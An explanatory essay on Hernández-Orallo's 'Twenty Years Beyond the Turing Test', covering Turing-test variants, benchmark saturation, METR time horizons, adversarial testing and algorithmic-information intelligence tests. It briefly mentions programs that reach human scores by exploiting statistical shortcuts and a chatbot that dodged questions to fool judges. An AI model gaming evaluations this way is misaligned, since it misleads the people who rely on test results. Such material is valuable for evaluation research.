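# Hernández-Orallo's "Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test": evaluating AI without human judges

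## The Turing test, its variants and the case for leaving it behind

In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo argues that researchers evaluating artificial intelligence should stop using humans as the standard a machine has to match and as the judges of whether it has matched it. He argues that machines should do the judging and choose each question based on the answers so far, and that results should go on scales of difficulty that extend past the human level. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* titled *Rethinking, Reworking and Revolutionising the Turing Test*, seventy years after the mathematician Alan Turing published his idea for the test.

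Hernández-Orallo is a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València. He is also director of research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, according to King's E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests* (2025), the programme of a conference he helped organise. According to the biography published with a paper he wrote with Loe and colleagues, his doctorate is in logic and philosophy of science, which may explain why he moves so easily between the two literatures. The "twenty years" of his title run from his earlier paper "Beyond the Turing Test" (2000).

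### Who judges whom

In the Turing test, a judge questions a machine and a human and must say which is which. The test has three roles: the judge, a reference who is genuine, and an imitator who pretends to be genuine. In Turing's 1950 version, a computer posed as a woman, and the reference was an actual woman. Turing may have had in mind Victorian parlour games in which a judge had to tell a man from a woman by written notes. Later readers dropped gender from the test, and the computer now poses as a human.

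People have been changing these roles for decades. The table gives seven of the nine variants that Hernández-Orallo lists.

| Variant | Judge | Imitator | Reference | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Human | Computer posing as a woman | Woman | Typed text |
| Standard Turing test | Human | Computer posing as a human | Human | Typed text |
| BotPrize | Human | Computer posing as a human | Human | Video game |
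| Turing test with compression | Human, plus a measure of size | Computer posing as a human | Human | Typed text |
| Matching pennies | None | Each of two computers, posing as the other | The other computer | Binary choices |
| Watt's inverted test | Computer | Computer posing as a human | Human | Typed text |
| CAPTCHA | Computer | Computer posing as a human | None | Any |

BotPrize was a competition inside the shooting game *Unreal Tournament*, where programmers tried to build a player that human judges could not tell from a person. In the late 1990s, David Dowe and Alan Hájek argued that the Turing test should include compression problems. To compress a text well, a program has to find the regularities in it, and they took that as a sign of understanding. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player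 has to predict the other while staying hard to predict, so, unlike in the other variants, each is both imitator and judge, and the coins settle the result.

That leaves only two rows with a machine as the judge, and neither uses it to measure how capable an AI system is. The inverted test, which Stuart Watt proposed in 1996, examines the judge itself and counts a machine as intelligent if it can tell humans from machines, a criterion that Hernández-Orallo disputes. In a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, a machine does judge others, but it only sorts them into people and bots. Conveniently, a CAPTCHA needs no human alongside for comparison, so the whole procedure runs automatically.

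CAPTCHAs no longer fit Hernández-Orallo's 2020 description of them as trivial for humans and challenging for the best AI. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer used image-recognition models to solve every picture challenge they met in Google's widely used system, where earlier attempts had solved about 70%. They also found evidence that the system relied heavily on a visitor's cookies and browsing history, so the puzzles mattered less to the result than they appeared to. An automated judge that uses a fixed kind of question is evidently no safer from imitators than a human judge.

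### What is wrong with it as a measure

The oldest objection Hernández-Orallo collects is that the Turing test measures "humanity" rather than intelligence. The cognitive scientist Robert French (2012) pointed out in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* that a judge can catch a computer by asking about the quirks of human sight, hearing and touch, or by looking at how long various mental tasks take. A machine that has never had a body will get such questions wrong however well it reasons. A program that multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly would also be easy to identify, so its makers would have to slow it down before it could pass.

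The Turing test also gives only a pass or a fail. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, shows how little one can learn from such a result. Hugh Loebner established it in 1990, and it ran until 2019 without ever awarding its prize for a program that judges could not tell from a human, according to *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). A program that judges identified from its first reply would get the same mark for that prize as one that fooled them for an hour. Critics also complained that the contest rewarded superficial tricks.

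The tricks also support a more technical objection, that open conversation is a poor measuring instrument. A good instrument is reliable, so repeated measurements give about the same result. It also has what psychologists call measurement invariance, so a given score means the same thing for every subject. Open conversation has neither property to any useful degree, because one judge may ask about the weather and another about chess, and the imitator can steer either conversation.

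In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of its judges, and its promoters declared this a win. According to *Scientific American*, it posed as a sarcastic 13-year-old boy from Odessa and never answered a question directly. Judges could excuse almost any bad answer as that of a boy writing in a foreign language. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, wrote that the details of the experiment only confirmed his view that the test "says little about machine intelligence".

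Hernández-Orallo adds that when an imitator fools a judge, either the imitator is good, the judge is bad, or both. This seems to me the most damaging objection to using the test to produce a score.

The verdict alone cannot separate the two. The test is so open-ended that one can always propose adding something to the conversation, such as a robot body or a set of compression problems, but Hernández-Orallo thinks most of these additions bring new difficulties without removing the old ones.

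*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that the test could still serve as an ultimate evaluation of general intelligence if researchers adapted it. Its experiment compared a simple version with an enhanced one, in which participants used a dual-chat interface, and AI deceived people easily only in the simple version. This is a fair case for better design, but it also supports the complaint about reliability, since the machine's apparent ability changed with the setup. Redesigning the test also doesn't answer the first objection, because even a more careful version would still measure likeness to humans.

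Turing is not really to blame for this. He wrote the 1950 paper to answer nine arguments against the possibility of intelligent machines, and the word "test" became common only later, after some interviews and much commentary. The philosopher Aaron Sloman, whom Hernández-Orallo quotes, says that Turing "did not propose his 'imitation game' as a test for intelligence", though he sometimes slipped into calling it one. The founders of AI seem to have read him the same way. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never considered running practical Turing tests and took the proposal as a definition of the problem. That paper dates the fashion for actual contests to the early 1990s. So one can defend Turing's thought experiment and still agree with Hernández-Orallo about the contests.

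### The five demands of 2000

The charge that the test puts humans at the centre is somewhat ironic, since Turing's point, according to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, was that "there might be inhuman ways of being intelligent". Akman and Blackburn (2000) opened *Alan Turing and Artificial Intelligence*, their editorial to a set of journal papers on Turing, with this remark. In "Beyond the Turing Test", published in the same volume of the journal, Hernández-Orallo called for a measure that would allow for this possibility and be non-Boolean, factorial, non-anthropocentric, computational and meaningful.

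"Non-Boolean" means that the result comes in degrees, like a temperature, whereas the Turing test gives something closer to a yes or no. "Factorial" means that there are separate results for separate capabilities, so that a single verdict does not hide the difference between a system's excellent language and its hopeless spatial reasoning. Hernández-Orallo later developed this requirement in some detail for the OECD in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, which sets out a taxonomy of 14 abilities that an AI system might have or lack independently of one another.

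An ordinary IQ test would meet both of these demands, since it yields a graded score and usually several sub-scores. But it fails the third, that a test be non-anthropocentric, meaning that humans do not serve as the reference, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people. This is a practical problem because computer programs can do well at IQ tests. As Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues observed in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, they can do so because the tests measure narrow abilities, on the assumption that these reflect a person's abilities across a broad set of tasks. That assumption may hold for people, but a program written to complete number series may be able to do nothing else.

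The fourth demand, "computational", is that the test be defined in terms of information processing, which is what intelligence is taken to be. Psychologists normally measure a question's difficulty by counting how many people get it wrong. Hernández-Orallo wanted to calculate the difficulty from the question itself, as his C-test does for letter series. The last demand, "meaningful", is that the tester know what the score measures. Eugene Goostman convinced about one judge in three, but nobody could say how much of that result came from skill with language and how much from people's patience with teenagers.

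These requirements are demanding, and the field did not adopt them. Others followed the same general approach over the next two decades, but Hernández-Orallo concedes that the use of such tests in practice "has been very limited".

### Why the test lingers

That concession, that nobody has found or at least agreed on a working replacement, is his first explanation for why the Turing test has survived. Many have looked for one. He notes with some amusement that several later papers, a 2015 workshop and a special issue of *AI Magazine* all used his title, "Beyond the Turing Test", or something very close to it. People also keep building new versions of the test. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), for instance, describes a symmetric one with several AIs and several humans.

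His other main explanation is the idea of "human-level" AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes this as a machine that can carry out human professions at least as well as a typical human, and the roboticist Murray Shanahan as one that can match humans in nearly every sphere of intellectual activity. Both descriptions, like the Turing test, measure machines against humans. Hernández-Orallo thinks they also encourage people to see intelligence as a single scale with humans at the highest known point, which makes it seem sensible to ask when machines will reach that level. He believes that abilities can vary independently, in which case there may be no such date, and forecasts of it are impossible to check.

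The question of arrival came up again in February 2026, when *Nature* published a comment by four academics at the University of California San Diego. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. Their fields run from philosophy and linguistics to machine learning, and Erika Johnson set out their reasoning for the university. No individual human knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so it is unfair to demand this of a machine. What matters is breadth across domains and real competence within them. They weigh the evidence in three tiers: ordinary literacy and conversation, which they call the Turing-test level; then expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving; then revolutionary discoveries of a kind that few people ever make. Large language models, they judged, had already reached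 the first two. (Other researchers at the same university had found in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.)

The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter to which Hernández-Orallo contributes, summed this up as the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived "by Turing Test's standards". The summary is a little ungenerous, because the second tier asks for much more than passable conversation. But it is partly right, because Chen and his co-authors still set the standard for general intelligence by what individual humans have. They do accept that machines may think in an unhuman way, and they argue that a machine need not have a working body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. By the newsletter's account, they want the debate to be about degree, and not about whether machines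 have crossed some fixed threshold.

Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, responded to the comment that a system might far exceed people on some measures and still fail at seemingly trivial tasks, in which case it should not necessarily count as AGI. One can reply that people fail at trivial tasks too. Such a system is hard to sum up in a single overall verdict, even a graded one, and a list of what it can and cannot do would make the dispute less pressing. Hernández-Orallo had asked for roughly that in 2000.

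The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told *Communications of the ACM* that society is placing "truly massive bets" on AGI being close, in large part because language models arguably pass the Turing test. He considers the models deeply flawed imitators. By contrast, King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* reports that Google's James Manyika, at the Cambridge conference of October 2025, took it as settled that language models pass the test and asked "now what?"

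Hernández-Orallo has since given his own answer as first author of *The next Turing tests*, a Policy Forum article written with Collins and colleagues and published in *Science* in August 2026. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre, the seven authors accept that researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. They complain that its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes how people talk about AGI and superintelligence.

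They propose three standpoints in its place. Under "diversity", an evaluator asks whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. Under "partnership", the evaluator asks whether working with the system supports people's thinking over time or leaves them dependent and less skilled. Under "systemicity", the evaluator considers society as a whole, including people who never use the system.

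The first of these restates the old demand for separate, non-anthropocentric measures, but the other two depart from the 2020 paper. A machine judge with a perfect scale of ability could establish that a tutoring program knows algebra, but someone would still have to test the pupils to find out whether they were learning any.

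## The argument: why replace human judges, and with what

### The human yardstick

Charts of AI progress often mark human performance with a flat line. CIFAR-10, for example, is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them) in which programs sort small photographs into categories. The line on its chart shows the accuracy of an average person, and image-recognition programs have passed it. Hernández-Orallo asks what it could mean to be above such a line, since people wrote the labels that count as correct, and a program can beat the average person only by matching those labels more often than that person does.

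Once AI systems reach the human score on a benchmark, researchers usually replace it with a harder one. The language benchmark GLUE gave way to SuperGLUE, and the game *StarCraft* to *StarCraft II*. David Schlangen calls this cycle "challenge-solve-and-replace". Some programs reach the human score through shortcuts, such as exploiting statistical quirks in the data, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. Whether or not the programs used shortcuts, researchers then have to find tasks that people can still do and machines can't, which gets harder each time.

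Tasks differ in what lies beyond the human score, and Hernández-Orallo distinguishes four cases. In the "ceiling" case, no score above the human one is possible. The Turing test is one example. Generating realistic human voices is another, since a program can't sound more human than a real person.

In the "projectional" case, scores can go beyond the human level but are no longer meaningful. A program called the Hybrid Reward Architecture reached the maximum score in *Pac-Man*, 999,990 points. That is roughly 4 times the best human score of about 266,330, and 64 times the average human score of 15,693. Neither ratio measures how much better the program plays, because the points are arbitrary. If the game's designers had made ghosts worth twice as much, both ratios could have changed without anyone playing differently.

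The "transitional" case covers tasks that testers can make harder once machines have caught up with people. For example, testers can add measured amounts of blur or noise to the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and measure how well each system still recognizes them. The "universal" case covers tasks whose standard is independent of human performance. Whether a patient develops brain cancer within, say, five years doesn't depend on any doctor's prediction, so testers can score doctors and programs against the same outcome.

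Hernández-Orallo wants evaluation to move towards the last two cases, but he doesn't think this is possible for every task. For example, a good translation has to affect its readers as the original affected its readers, and he finds it hard to see how one could evaluate that without people.

### Do benchmarks still wear out?

Benchmarks do saturate, though perhaps not for the reason Hernández-Orallo gives. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found 29 saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to tell apart. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the expected statistical error in that gap. The index equals 1 when the models tie. They counted a benchmark as saturated if its index was at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about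 0.6 of the expected error.

The figure of 29 depends a good deal on how one estimates the error. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in each test with its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions counted as if it had 100. They did this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but it also makes real differences between models look like noise. When they used the full number, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same band of saturation.

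Their definition of saturation also doesn't use human scores. Models can all score above the human level on a benchmark and still be easy to tell apart. So the study supports the complaint that fixed tests become less useful over time, but it doesn't show that comparing models with humans is the cause. A benchmark without a human baseline could saturate just as fast. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. The remedies they recommend include refreshing benchmarks regularly and writing questions to defeat current models, which goes some way towards a tester that adapts.

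The evaluation group METR uses a subtler comparison with humans. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by the average time of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success from the human time. The system's "time horizon" is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. This improves on a flat line marking human performance, because the result is a length of time instead of a single level to pass.

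But saturation became a problem again. METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described them as nearly saturated. Her example was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update added tasks that would take people far longer and still used human time to measure difficulty.

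The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. A system therefore progresses from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

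For some tasks, METR had no successful human attempt to time and had to use a rough estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of such uncertainties in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. Human time seems good enough for tracking the pace of progress, but it is less good for measuring a given system's ability, and it has no firm value for a task that no person can finish.

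### Producing, solving and verifying

People also write most of the questions and mark many of the answers. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes between producing a test question, solving it, and verifying the solution. Computer scientists have long separated solving from verifying, since a puzzle can take hours to solve and seconds to check. He notes that any of the three can be the hardest. He uses the term "cognitive-judge problem" for the habit of overlooking the mental effort of producing and verifying.

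Some tests take hardly any effort to create and check. A computer can generate a random world of blocks and check whether a program has survived in it for 1,000 steps. A small maze that is difficult to escape from takes more thought to design, but checking whether a robot has got out is trivial. Similarly, it is hard to come up with an interesting conjecture and hard to prove it, but easier to check a proof.

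Anyone can pick a poem to be translated, but judging the translation requires thinking about sense, tone and rhythm in two languages, which is much of the work of translating. Practical tasks can also be hard to judge. Verifying that a navigation device has found the best route requires comparing that route with many others.

When verification is hard, evaluators usually fall back on human judges. Their verdicts are subjective and sometimes biased, and collecting them takes time and money. Evaluators can train the judges, but Hernández-Orallo expects the judges to reach a plateau set by their abilities and motivation, while the systems they judge keep improving. He asks whether anyone today could think up a chess position with a way out that a computer would miss.

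### From Turing learning to adversarial testing

His solution comes from a method for training AI. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two programs train against each other. A generator makes, for instance, pictures of cockerels. A discriminator sees these along with real photographs and has to say which are real. Each mistake by the discriminator counts against it and in favour of the generator, so both have to improve. The generator can't simply copy the photographs. It usually compresses them into a small set of variables, a "latent space", and makes new pictures by choosing new values for these. (One of the cockerels that Hernández-Orallo generated this way looked like conjoined twins.)

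Li, Gauci and Groß named the general idea "Turing learning" because it closely resembles the Turing test, with a machine as judge. Hernández-Orallo takes two testing schemes from it.

| | Turing learning | Turing testing | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Good imitations | Telling an imitator from a reference | Measuring one system |
| Who asks | Usually nobody; the discriminator receives examples | Machine judge | Machine tester |
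| Who learns | Generator and discriminator | Judge, and optionally the imitator | Tester and system under test |
| What earns a reward | Fooling the discriminator, or not being fooled | For the judge, a correct identification | For the tester, informative questions; for the system, good scores |
| What is gone | Human judge | Human judge | Human judge and reference |

In Turing testing, the judge questions the reference and the imitator, choosing each question based on the answers so far. It can improve whenever it finds out whether its verdict was right. Its makers can train it beforehand and decide whether it should keep learning from one test to the next. During the test, they must control its access to the outside world, because it might otherwise look up the imitator on the internet.

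Adversarial testing drops the reference, so the system being tested has nothing to imitate. The tester questions a single system to find out how capable it is, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed in 2010 with their anytime test. Without a reference for comparison, the tester needs a scale of difficulty, which is why the transitional and universal cases matter so much to the argument. The name "adversarial" is slightly misleading, because a tester that only tried to make the system fail could ask impossible questions and learn nothing.

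### What makes a question informative

Educational testers have worked on this since the 1970s and call it adaptive testing. A computer asks a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, so it needs fewer questions to estimate a person's ability.

The reason is a matter of simple probability. Suppose that a question has only two possible results, right and wrong, and that p is the chance that the system gets it right. The information in the result, in bits, is then

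H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A question that the system gets right half the time gives 1 bit of information, the most a right-or-wrong result can give. A question it gets right 90% of the time gives about 0.47 bits, and one it gets right 99% of the time gives 0.08. Ten questions at the 90% level therefore give less information than five at the 50% level. Questions that the system almost always gets wrong are as uninformative as those it almost always gets right.

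This isn't quite enough to choose good questions. A system that guesses at random on a true-or-false question is also right half the time, and the full bit of information is then about luck. Item response theory, the statistical method that adaptive tests commonly use, therefore estimates both how difficult each question is and how sharply it distinguishes more able test-takers from less able ones. Hernández-Orallo also wants the tester to look for surprises, such as an easy question that a strong system gets wrong.

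### The two conditions, and a map of behaviour

The proposal has two conditions. Evaluators should replace human judges with machines that improve along with the systems they test, and they should remove the reference that systems are compared with wherever they can. Turing testing meets only the first condition. Hernández-Orallo illustrates the second with self-driving cars, and argues that it would be absurd to aim for a car that drives like an average person when one can measure accidents, efficiency and pollution directly. He holds that tests can have absolute scales without a ceiling only if they meet both conditions.

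Hernández-Orallo still sees a use for comparison. A judge that can tell two systems apart can also estimate how similar they are, and researchers could use those estimates to group humans, animals and machines by behaviour in a kind of taxonomy. A system that acts partly at random would sometimes differ even from itself, so the judge would have to compare underlying traits, as psychologists do with human personalities. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 tests for n systems, or 4,950 for a hundred. Adversarial testing would need only a hundred, because it places each system on the same scales and researchers can then calculate the distances between them. Humans would form a cloud of positions on those scales, since people differ so much from one another.

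### Can a judge that does not understand detect understanding?

Watt's inverted test gives a more precise reason to doubt this. In *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, Watt argues that the faculty people evolved for predicting and understanding each other biases the observer in a Turing test. Hernández-Orallo uses this point against human judges, who see minds most readily in things that resemble themselves. But if Watt is also right that the ability to tell humans from machines is enough to make a machine intelligent, nobody can build a competent judge for the Turing test without first building the intelligence the judge is supposed to look for.

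Robert French replied in 1996 that a mindless program could pass the inverted test. It would need a list of questions that bring out the quirks of human thought, and a record of how people usually answer them. It could then compare each new set of answers with the record. This seems right, and it supports the use of machine judges in general. But it fits less well with Hernández-Orallo's second condition, because the record comes from people, so they would still be the reference even if none of them took part in the test.

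Hernández-Orallo rejects Watt's criterion for a different reason. Programs that analyse social networks can estimate people's personalities better than other people can, and he takes this as a sign that judges without intelligence may do well. This evidence is rather weak because a program can estimate personality from correlations alone, and it isn't obvious that a program can detect understanding in the same way.

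His better answer is that a tester has to move quickly to borderline questions, where a system that understands and one that doesn't would give different answers. A system can do well on ordinary questions for many reasons, including shortcuts. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could write news articles that human judges told from human-written ones with only 52% accuracy, when guessing would have given 50%. But when asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it answered Queen Elizabeth I.

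A machine can do some of this without understanding anything. Hernández-Orallo cites research in which Zhou and colleagues generated sentences with different wording but the same logical meaning, and found that the language models of the time did no better than chance. The program that generated the sentences didn't have to understand them, because it built them by rules that preserve meaning. This answers the objection where such rules exist. Hernández-Orallo leaves open how much intelligence a judge needs for everything else.

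### Who checks the judge?

In Turing learning, whoever runs the training knows which pictures came from a camera, so they can immediately see every mistake the discriminator makes. Adversarial testing removes the reference, and so loses these known answers. This doesn't matter for a maze, where anyone can see whether the robot is out, but it matters a great deal for the poetic translation. Keeping a human translation as the reference wouldn't help much, because the judge would learn to notice departures from the human version and would mark a machine down even for improving on it.

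So the schemes work best on tasks that were already easy to verify, and worst on those for which evaluators most often turn to people. Hernández-Orallo partly concedes this. He points out that a person can recognise a good musician without being able to play, and that evaluators can avoid the cognitive-judge problem where judging is easier than performing. He accepts that this may not be true in every domain, and he lists how much computation a tester needs, relative to the system it tests, as one of the open questions.

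*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, a later proposal, requires less of judges because nobody has to follow the whole solution. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, it accepts an answer unless someone can point to a specific mistake that others can check, and early results gave usable rankings on difficult mathematics. The method suits mathematics, where one false step can invalidate a proof, but it can miss weaknesses in a translation, which may be dull without containing errors.

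Designing good tests is no easier to hand over to AI. For its November 2026 update, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff still reviewed the work themselves and judged none of the evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen to "borderline above the bar" from well below it a year earlier.

### Does intelligence depend on human responses?

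Another objection is philosophical and would apply even to a machine judge that never made a mistake. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* describes the orthodox reading of Turing, on which a machine thinks if and only if its behaviour in the game matches a human's. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot has argued instead that Turing's concept of intelligence is response-dependent, meaning that whether something is intelligent depends partly on whether it appears so to an average human interrogator under the right conditions. Turing himself called intelligence an "emotional" concept in 1948. Michael Wheeler discusses both ideas in "Deceptive Appearances", published in *Rethinking, Reworking and Revolutionising the Turing Test*, the same journal issue as Hernández-Orallo's paper.

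If intelligence is like tastiness, human judges can't be replaced. A machine might accurately predict which soups people will enjoy, but if it disagreed with everyone who had tasted a soup, the machine would be wrong. On this view, a machine judge of intelligence could only predict what human judges would decide.

Heat may be the better comparison. People first identified it by touch, and they now trust a thermometer over their own hands. If human responses only settle what the word "intelligence" refers to, instruments could likewise replace human judges in measuring it.

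Hernández-Orallo doesn't discuss this objection. He asks researchers to separate humanlike behaviour from intelligent behaviour, which already assumes that intelligence is more like heat. He could also stop using the word "intelligence" and speak only of capabilities. That would be enough for many of them, because whether a proof is valid or a car has crashed doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It wouldn't be enough for translating jokes, because a translated joke has to make someone laugh.

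## Formal theory: intelligence tests built from algorithmic information

An absolute scale needs questions whose difficulty a tester can work out without first trying them on people. Since the late 1990s, Hernández-Orallo has looked for such questions in algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it. Few people used the resulting tests, but they are worth studying in detail because their designers built some and tried them on both people and machines.

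### Difficulty in bits

Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a given object x on a chosen universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

A thousand repetitions of "10" have low complexity because a short program can print the pair in a loop. The results of 2,000 coin flips almost always have high complexity, since no program much shorter than the list of results can produce them.

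The choice of machine matters little for long objects. Any universal machine can imitate another by running a translation program of fixed length, so the complexity of x on the two machines differs by at most a constant. But for short objects, that constant can be larger than the complexity itself.

A greater problem is that nobody can compute K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out every shorter program, and some of those may run forever without anyone being able to prove it. The computer scientist Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, avoids this by adding the logarithm of the running time:

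Kt_U(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) }.

Suppose that a 10-bit program produces x in 1,024 steps and a 14-bit program produces it in 16. The first totals 10 + 10 = 20 bits and the second 14 + 4 = 18, so the longer but faster program gives the lower value for Kt. A program that runs for too long can't give the minimum, so the search for the minimum eventually ends.

The sum is also a natural measure of difficulty. Levin's search tries all programs and gives more time to the shorter ones. It finds a program p within about 2^length(p) × time(p) steps, and the logarithm of that number is the sum that Kt minimises. Each additional bit of Kt therefore doubles the number of steps. In the example, the 18-bit solution takes about 262,000 steps to find and the 20-bit one about a million.

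### Letter series with one answer

In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used Kt to build the C-test, in which test-takers continue letter series much like those in IQ tests. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives three examples.

| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

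The first series moves forward three letters at a time. The second alternates between two series, one going backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and the other skipping every second letter (a, c, e, g).

Each series in the C-test must have one dominant pattern. Hernández-Orallo (2026) explains in *Artificiality's First Exam* that the series a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, but d if the rule is to write a once and every later letter twice. The two rules are about equally long, so answering d is not a mistake. The C-test admits a series only when its shortest explanation is clearly shorter than any rival. This also makes the choice of machine less important, since a different machine would change the answer only if it reversed a large difference in length.

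The test is scored by multiplying the share of correct answers at each difficulty h by h^e and adding up the results. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, points out that e = 0 gives every difficulty the same weight. With e = 1, full marks at difficulty 14 would count twice as much as full marks at difficulty 7.

The published test used series with difficulties from 7 to 14, because its makers found those below 7 trivial and those above 14 very challenging. People did worse as the computed difficulty rose, so a calculation that used no human data predicted something about human performance. Their scores also correlated strongly with their IQ test results. However, in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) describe the experimental procedure as amateur and note that many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ.

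### A student project passes

The C-test was meant for machines as well as people, but a very simple program undermined its use for machines. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) described the program in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. A third-year student wrote it in about 960 lines of Perl, as a quarter of a semester's work. The program identified the type of question from keywords and then tried a few rules, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant or summing the last two numbers. For word-completion questions, it searched a list of 25,143 words.

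Sanghi and Dowe's program averaged 96.27 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of about 100, though nobody would call it intelligent. Its scores ranged from 59 on a test from a website to 112.5 on one of the psychologist Hans Eysenck's tests. People helped by retyping most of the questions into a form the program could read. When it had no method for a question with n options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a mark, the expected score from guessing.

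It could also score slightly better than humans on the C-test, according to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, who describe this as a "fatal torpedo" for their research plan. The calculation of difficulty was still valid, because Kt estimates the effort of finding a pattern from scratch, whereas the programmers had found the common patterns in advance and written them into the program. But the C-test could no longer be considered universal, since it was narrow in the same way as IQ tests.

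### Every environment at once

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter objected that the C-test is passive, since the examinee predicts a series but can't affect it. They replaced the series with environments, in which an agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards. A chimpanzee that gets a banana for pressing the button under a ball is in such an environment, and so is a program playing a video game.

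Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ and V is the total reward the agent can expect in each, which is never more than 1. Simple environments count for more. Full reward in an environment of complexity 3 adds 1/8 to the score, and full reward in one of complexity 10 adds 1/1,024, so an agent would need to succeed in 128 of the latter to make up for failing in one of the former.

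This definition is admirably general, but nobody can administer it as a test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe pointed out in 2010 that K is uncomputable, there are infinitely many environments, and the agent's life in each is infinite. They also objected that, by their estimate, the 16 or so environments of complexity 4 or less would have about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the others, where more interesting things might happen. A highly intelligent agent that was careless with trivial tasks would score badly. Many of the simplest environments are also useless for testing because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

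The 95% figure depends partly on how one writes programs as strings of bits. In a 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo showed that under some codings the weights halve with every additional bit, while under others they fall so slowly that they look almost flat over low complexities. Simple environments still get more weight than difficult ones, but how much more depends partly on the coding. He thought a tester would want difficult environments to get more weight, or at least equal weight.

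### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed choosing the agent's environments according to its performance. They first restricted which environments could be used. A "balanced" environment has rewards between −1 and 1 and gives a random agent 0 on average, so an agent can't gain by acting quickly and thoughtlessly. In a "reward-sensitive" environment, the agent's actions always continue to make a difference. Draughts fails this condition because a player can be in a position where every move loses. They defined an environment's complexity as its program length plus the logarithm of its longest response time, which makes complexity computable and excludes environments that leave the agent waiting for hours.

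The test then works as a loop:

1. Start with complexity ξ = 1 and a time slot τ of one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If there is none left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent act until the time runs out, and record its average reward.
4. Change the complexity to ξ + ξ × reward/2.
5. Make τ longer by half and return to step 2.

If an agent at complexity ξ = 8 earns an average reward of 0.5, the complexity rises to 8 + 8 × 0.25 = 10. If it then earns −0.4, the complexity falls to 10 − 10 × 0.2 = 8. The tester can stop at any moment. The score is the average of the rewards so far, which is 0.05 in this example.

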